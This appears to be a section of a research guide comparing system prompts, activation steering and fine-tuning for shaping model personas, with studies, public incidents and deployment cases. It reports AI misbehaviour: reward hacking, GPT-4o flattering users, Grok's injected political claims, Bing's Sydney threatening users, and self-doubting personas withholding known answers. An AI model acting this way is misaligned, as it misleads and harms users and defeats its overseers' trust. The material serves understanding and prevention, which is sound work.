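How far a trained behaviour spreads also depends on which character the training prompt brings out. Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models, each under one of 15 system prompts, on four behaviours, including mentioning goblins and flattering users. Behaviours learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts. The further a prompt's activations were from the default persona's, the more the behaviour was limited to that prompt (r = 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama).

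To test whether closeness to the default causes the spread, they first trained a model to answer under a "playful" prompt much as it did by default, then taught it sycophancy under that prompt. Sycophancy was only 5.6 points stronger under the playful prompt than under others, compared with 26.0 points without the first step. They also tried penalising changes to a reference persona during reinforcement learning, which cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, while the model still became more accurate at its task.

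A developer who trains the blunt editor on harsh reviews with no system prompt is teaching the Assistant to be harsh. To limit the bluntness to reviews, the developer should keep the editor's prompt in those training examples and check how the model behaves without it. If some of the reviews are contemptuous, the developer could add an instruction to only those examples that asks for contempt. The finished model then needs testing with the editor's own prompt, because a request for bluntness may be close enough to a request for contempt to make the model contemptuous.

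## Choosing between a prompt, an activation edit and training

Few experiments have compared a prompt, a steering vector and fine-tuning on the same model with the same tests. *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* (Handa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does so for two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B.

They tried to raise each of the Big Five traits separately. For prompting, they gave the model sample answers for all five traits and then told it to adopt one of them. For fine-tuning, they trained one LoRA adapter per trait. They tried steering only on Gemma, adding an averaged vector at a single layer. A classifier scored how strongly the answers showed the trait, from 0 to 1. To measure how much each method hurt the model's other abilities, the researchers also ran MMLU and GAIA, a set of practical tasks for AI assistants. The table averages their results over the five traits.

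| Model and method | Change in trait score | Change in MMLU (points) | Change in GAIA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, prompt with examples | +0.69 | −7.0 | +7.8 |
| Gemma, fine-tuning | +0.74 | −7.2 | −5.6 |
| Gemma, steering | +0.39 | −26.0 | −7.4 |
| Llama, prompt with examples | +0.65 | −1.6 | −2.4 |
| Llama, fine-tuning | +0.75 | −1.2 | +2.0 |

Fine-tuning produced the strongest traits overall, but only because of its lead on agreeableness. It raised that trait by 0.97 on Gemma and 0.95 on Llama, while the prompt raised it by 0.50 and 0.32. Across the other four traits, the prompt was slightly stronger on both models.

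Handa and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning's stronger traits come with a loss of ability, but their figures support this only weakly. The prompt and fine-tuning lowered MMLU scores by about the same amount. Gemma's GAIA scores differ between the two methods, but that test had 53 questions, so a drop of 5.6 points is three questions, and the researchers ran each test once.

Steering did worst on both counts. With the agreeableness vector, Gemma's MMLU score fell by 45 points. That drop would take a model from 70% to 25%, the score expected from random guessing, so the steered Gemma had probably stopped giving usable answers. The researchers chose each vector's strength by how well it brought out the trait, which favours strengths that damage other abilities. Heyman and Vandeputte's trained vectors did about as well as a prompt, so the poor result here is mainly evidence against the simplest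 kind of steering.

The methods also differed in how much they changed social bias as a side effect. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, steering moved Gemma's bias score by up to 30 points, in either direction depending on the trait. Fine-tuning moved it by up to 22 points and the prompt by up to 7. The prompt and fine-tuning were closer on Llama, where they moved the score by up to 13 and 16 points.

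*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* compares the same three methods for instilling beliefs about oneself, in models of up to 70 billion parameters. The training data were a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, all written as if by someone with one such belief, such as being incapable. Each test question described a situation and offered six replies, one per belief, and the researchers recorded which reply the model gave the highest probability. Across ten models, training raised the share of replies that matched the target belief by 14 to 24 percentage points, and the best of five prompts raised it by 7 to 21. In three of the models, the researchers also tried a single steering vector, which at its best had 30% to 60% of the effect of training.

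Prompts reproduced most of the effects on behaviour too. On questions that both could answer, models trained on "incapable" reactions said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on "capable" ones. Putting the belief about capability in a prompt had a similar effect in three of the four models tested that way. Training made the effect more persistent, since the trained models kept 44% to 88% of the shift when the researchers replaced the training prompt with a standard assistant prompt or removed it.

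### Two studies that disagree about depth

None of those tests tried to make the model drop its persona. Two other studies did, and they reached opposite conclusions. In *Open Character Training*, prompted personas reverted to the Assistant fastest and trained ones held up best. Berczi and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 adopted a Voldemort persona more deeply from a two-sentence prompt than from fine-tuning. A commenter on the second study was sceptical because of this conflict, and asked whether larger models are just better at following system prompts.

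Size is only one of the differences.

| | *Open Character Training* | Personascope |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 4 to 8 billion parameters | GPT-4.1 for the comparison with fine-tuning |
| Personas | Manners for an assistant, such as sarcastic or loving | Famous figures, such as Voldemort and Stalin |
| Fine-tuning | Preference training, then introspection | Narrow fine-tuning |
| Pressure | "Drop the role-play", added to an ordinary request | Questions about identity, including a request to step out of character |
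| Success | The reply keeps the persona's manner | The model still speaks as the character |

The reader's suggestion probably explains part of the gap. In *Open Character Training*, the user told the prompted models to drop the role, which conflicted with their system prompt. Llama 3.1 8B rarely follows the system prompt in such conflicts. Its larger relative, Llama 3.3 70B, took on a deep Voldemort persona from a prompt alone, but Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't, so a model's training matters as well as its size.

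Prompts also work better for famous characters. "You are Lord Voldemort" was enough to make GPT-4.1 speak as him. No prompt that short would do the same for the over-apologetic "remorseful" assistant, which needed a whole constitution. But fame alone doesn't explain why the prompt beat fine-tuning, since the fine-tuned model was also playing Voldemort.

The prompted and fine-tuned Voldemort models may have been given different information. In the in-context version of this method, the examples give facts about a character's life without naming him, and the gated fine-tuning used similar facts. If the plain fine-tuning did too, that model had to infer the character's identity, while the prompt named Voldemort and told the model to stay in character. Clearer instructions would then explain part of the prompt's lead.

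### Asking Darwin whether he is sure

A newer study, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), separates the two kinds of fine-tuning. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B fifteen historical personas. Ten were real people, such as Darwin, and five were typical figures of an era. For each persona, they collected statements the person would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that light waves travel through an invisible aether.

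They presented such a statement as the persona's own words and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judge model decided whether the persona stood by the claim. In a second test, the persona answered a question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training, with the persona's prompt still in place | Llama stands by the claim | Llama reasons from it | Qwen stands by the claim | Qwen reasons from it |
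|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers | 14% | 35% | 17% | 26% |
| Open character training | 62% | 70% | 42% | 54% |

The personas stood by their claims less often with the prompt alone than after plain fine-tuning. But with the prompt alone, Llama identified as the character every time the researchers asked, compared with 98% of the time after plain fine-tuning. Personas that backed down often did so in character, so Darwin might concede the point about the aether and still sound like Darwin.

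This largely reconciles the two earlier studies. A prompt can make a large model speak as a character if the model doesn't refuse the role, and the identity questions in Personascope mostly measure that. Getting the model to keep the character's opinions is harder, and plain fine-tuning helps little. Berczi and colleagues therefore seem to have compared a prompt with a weak form of training. The advantage of open character training over plain fine-tuning was larger on the 70-billion-parameter model (48 points) than on the smaller one (24 points), so using a bigger model doesn't remove the need for the fuller training.

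But the trained models kept their persona prompts during these tests, so the results show what training adds to a prompt, not how well training works alone. The claims were also false, which was a good reason to give them up. A model may need less support to keep an opinion that there is no reason to doubt. For example, Naveed and Fain's "objective" prompt kept GPT-5.4-mini much more truthful under repeated challenges than it was by default.

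Sturgeon and colleagues also used a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. In Llama, plain fine-tuning raised the score of the persona's false beliefs by 0.05 and open character training raised it by 0.12. The probe may be measuring how plausible a statement sounds, but behaviour changed in the same direction. After open character training, Llama denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did, so training a character deeply enough to defend its opinions may also make it defend its mistakes.

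Training also seems to help a model keep its character through a long conversation. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated public meetings with prompted and fine-tuned speakers, and measured how recognisable each speaker was in early and late turns. Fine-tuning cut the average change between the two from 0.128 to 0.080. Six of the 18 comparisons showed no improvement, so a trained persona may not last longer.

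### An experiment that would separate the causes

To settle the conflict, researchers would have to vary the differences one at a time. They could take a small and a large model from one family, and a famous character and an invented one with equally full descriptions. Each model would get no training, plain fine-tuning or open character training, and would be tested with and without the persona's prompt. That makes 24 combinations, including the controls with neither prompt nor training. The researchers should test them all under the same pressures, such as a question about identity, a request to drop the manner and a challenge to an opinion. They should also repeat the training runs, which nobody did for Voldemort.

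If model size explains the conflict, prompted personas should fail on the small model and work on the large one, regardless of character. If the character's fame explains it, the invented character should do much worse than the famous one when both are only prompted. If the kind of training matters most, plain fine-tuning should add little at either size. The results for the historical personas make a mixed outcome most likely, in which a prompt is enough for identity on the large model but open character training does better on opinions at both sizes.

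### Characters that failed in public

Some well-known failures began with a change made by someone at the company that runs the chatbot. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. According to xAI's statement, quoted by IT-Online, the new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. Users noticed these answers, and heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that they continued for several hours.

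Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) adds that the change had bypassed xAI's code review and that the company didn't say who was responsible. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. After the May incident, xAI promised stricter reviews and a 24-hour team to monitor Grok's answers.

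During the incident, outsiders could see only Grok's replies. xAI then began publishing its prompts on GitHub, which lets anyone check the current instructions but doesn't show what caused a particular answer. Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll. When The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) covered this, xAI had not said whether the 14 May change caused it.

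Grok failed again in July 2025, when X removed some of its posts after complaints of antisemitism. xAI again responded by reversing changes to the prompt. By then it had committed to publishing its prompts, so outsiders could consult the instructions.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how an April 2025 training update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

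Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it launched the model based on the automated tests and the users' response.

The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and early usage had made the problem clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday, it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

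Outsiders couldn't inspect the training, and they saw the prompts only because someone had extracted them from ChatGPT. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that the earlier prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference. An OpenAI employee at first blamed the problem on the launch prompt, writing that it had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI later blamed training, though the prompt may well have made it worse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to revise both the training and the prompt.

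OpenAI changed the prompt in one evening and restored the old weights in about a day. Both took less time than recognising the problem, which took a weekend. The rollback was quick because OpenAI still had the earlier model. The goblins described in the previous section were harder to remove because they had already reached the next model.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also called Sydney, is an older example of a character that came from both a prompt and training. It threatened some of its users in February 2023, and outsiders had no way to measure how much the prompt and the training each contributed to its character.

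### The three methods side by side

The table combines these results with those from earlier sections. None of the comparisons includes prices, so the price row lists what a developer has to pay for.

| | System prompt | Activation steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Enough to speak as the character on willing models, but weaker at holding its opinions | Can hold a manner under pressure, but poor at imitating specific people | Deepest with preference training and introspection; plain fine-tuning may add little |
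| Stability | Fades in long conversations and fails if the software drops the text | Same push at every token; little evidence from long conversations | Stays without a prompt, but can weaken in agent work |
| Side effects | Can lower accuracy or raise sycophancy while in use | Can distort content and judgement while in use | Can reach conversations the developer never meant to change |
| Task cost | Usually small, with some large exceptions | None to severe, depending on strength and method | Usually small for benign characters, with drops on some tests |
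| Price | Extra text to process in every request | Little computing, but the developer has to run the model | Training data, computing time and a new round of tests |
| Speed of reversal | Next request, though old replies stay in the chat | Next request, though old replies stay in the chat | About a day for GPT-4o; much longer if the fault has entered later training |
| Who can inspect it | Anyone who can read the prompt | Whoever holds the vector, and only by testing its effects | Whoever holds the data and weights, and only by testing their effects |
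| Who has access | Almost any developer | Developers of open-weight models and the companies that own closed ones | The same groups, plus customers of companies that sell fine-tuning |

A developer can also combine these methods. Most products already combine prompting with training, since a system prompt works on top of whatever character the model's maker trained into it.

### A brand voice

A system prompt is the right choice for a furniture shop that wants its assistant to sound dry and brief. In the comparison by Handa and colleagues, a prompt with examples brought out most traits about as strongly as fine-tuning. The shop can rewrite the prompt for a new campaign without collecting any data, and the marketing team can read it, which is useful when someone asks why the assistant made a joke.

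The shop doesn't need much persona depth. When a customer says "just give me the delivery date", the model should give the date in plain words, because keeping up the persona's voice would annoy the customer.

The main risk is that the voice makes the assistant's answers less accurate. The shop should ask the assistant the same factual questions with and without the voice, especially if the voice is modest or self-deprecating. A persona that doubts itself may say "I don't know" about a delivery date it could have looked up.

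Training is worth considering if many products need the same voice or the prompt has become expensive to send. The developer could distil the prompt into a removable adapter, which leaves the original model available for other work. Steering makes sense mainly for a developer who already runs an open-weight model and whose prompt produces the right content but too faint a manner.

### A companion that runs for months

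A language-practice partner that talks to the same learner every day is a harder case. The developer should again start with a prompt, and should check that the software sends it on every turn. The agent in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* usually stopped speaking as its character when the software failed to do this. Summarising old conversations won't reliably undo drift, as Ding and colleagues found with coding agents.

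Even a complete prompt may lose its effect over a conversation. *Persistent Personas?* reports this decline in its characters. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, specific corrections slowed the decline far more than repeating the persona description did.

Emotional conversations need their own tests. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) measured how well seven models kept to constraints given during a dialogue. Overall retention ranged from 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the choice of model may matter more than the wording of the prompt. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept up a formal Victorian style for eight turns, then dropped it at an emotionally charged message. The same pattern appeared in 71% of the persona failures sampled. A companion will get many such messages, and although some loss of style is forgivable when the learner is upset, a loss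 of judgement would be much worse.

If the persona still drifts, the developer can train the companion's general manner into the weights. The learner's name, level and recent mistakes should stay in the prompt, because they change every week and a trained model would keep the old ones. The developer should check what the training examples imply about the speaker as well as how they sound, because a few hundred charmingly insecure replies could teach the model to withhold answers it knows.

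A developer who chooses those examples by how much learners like the replies is using the kind of signal that helped make GPT-4o flatter ChatGPT users. Learners would probably give high ratings to a language partner that never corrected their verbs. The developer should therefore score separately how well the model corrects mistakes, and keep the old weights in order to undo a bad update.

### A value that must hold against users

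A bank may require its assistant never to tell a customer that a loan is approved when it isn't. Customers will plead, insist and claim that a manager has already agreed. Following the rule under this pressure matters more than the assistant's style, so the bank needs more than one safeguard.

The easiest option for the bank is to choose a model whose maker has already trained it to be honest under pressure. Customers can't edit that default, and the prompt then only has to describe the particular case. A firm rule in the prompt helps, though even the strengthened rules in the tests by McCauley and colleagues sometimes failed.

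If the bank can fine-tune, it should use something closer to open character training than to a set of sample refusals, and should also keep the rule in the prompt. It then has to test the assistant with its real tools, because *character trained models can struggle to generalise* found much weaker personas in emails that agents sent than in chat. Even the best-trained historical personas gave up their claims in more than a third of cases when simply asked whether they were sure. Those claims were false, so the figure may overstate how often a model would give up honesty, but the bank should not rely on that.

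Anything that software can check should not depend on the model's character. For example, the assistant could discuss a loan freely while a separate program looks up the loan's status and blocks any message that announces an approval the bank hasn't given.

The bank also has to protect the value from its own staff. In the Grok case, someone inside the company changed what a public chatbot told everyone by making one unreviewed edit. Changes to a prompt that carries an important rule should need a second person's approval, and an alert should be sent if the text given to the model differs from the approved version. Weights are harder to change impulsively, but a harmful update is also harder to spot, so each new version needs the full set of pressure tests before customers use it.

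The blunt editor falls between the shop and the bank. A prompt is enough to set its manner, which is a matter of style. But the editor must also refuse to call a weak chapter strong just because the writer is disappointed, and this small value has to hold when users push against it. The developer can put that in the prompt too, and train the model only if the editor keeps giving in when tested.
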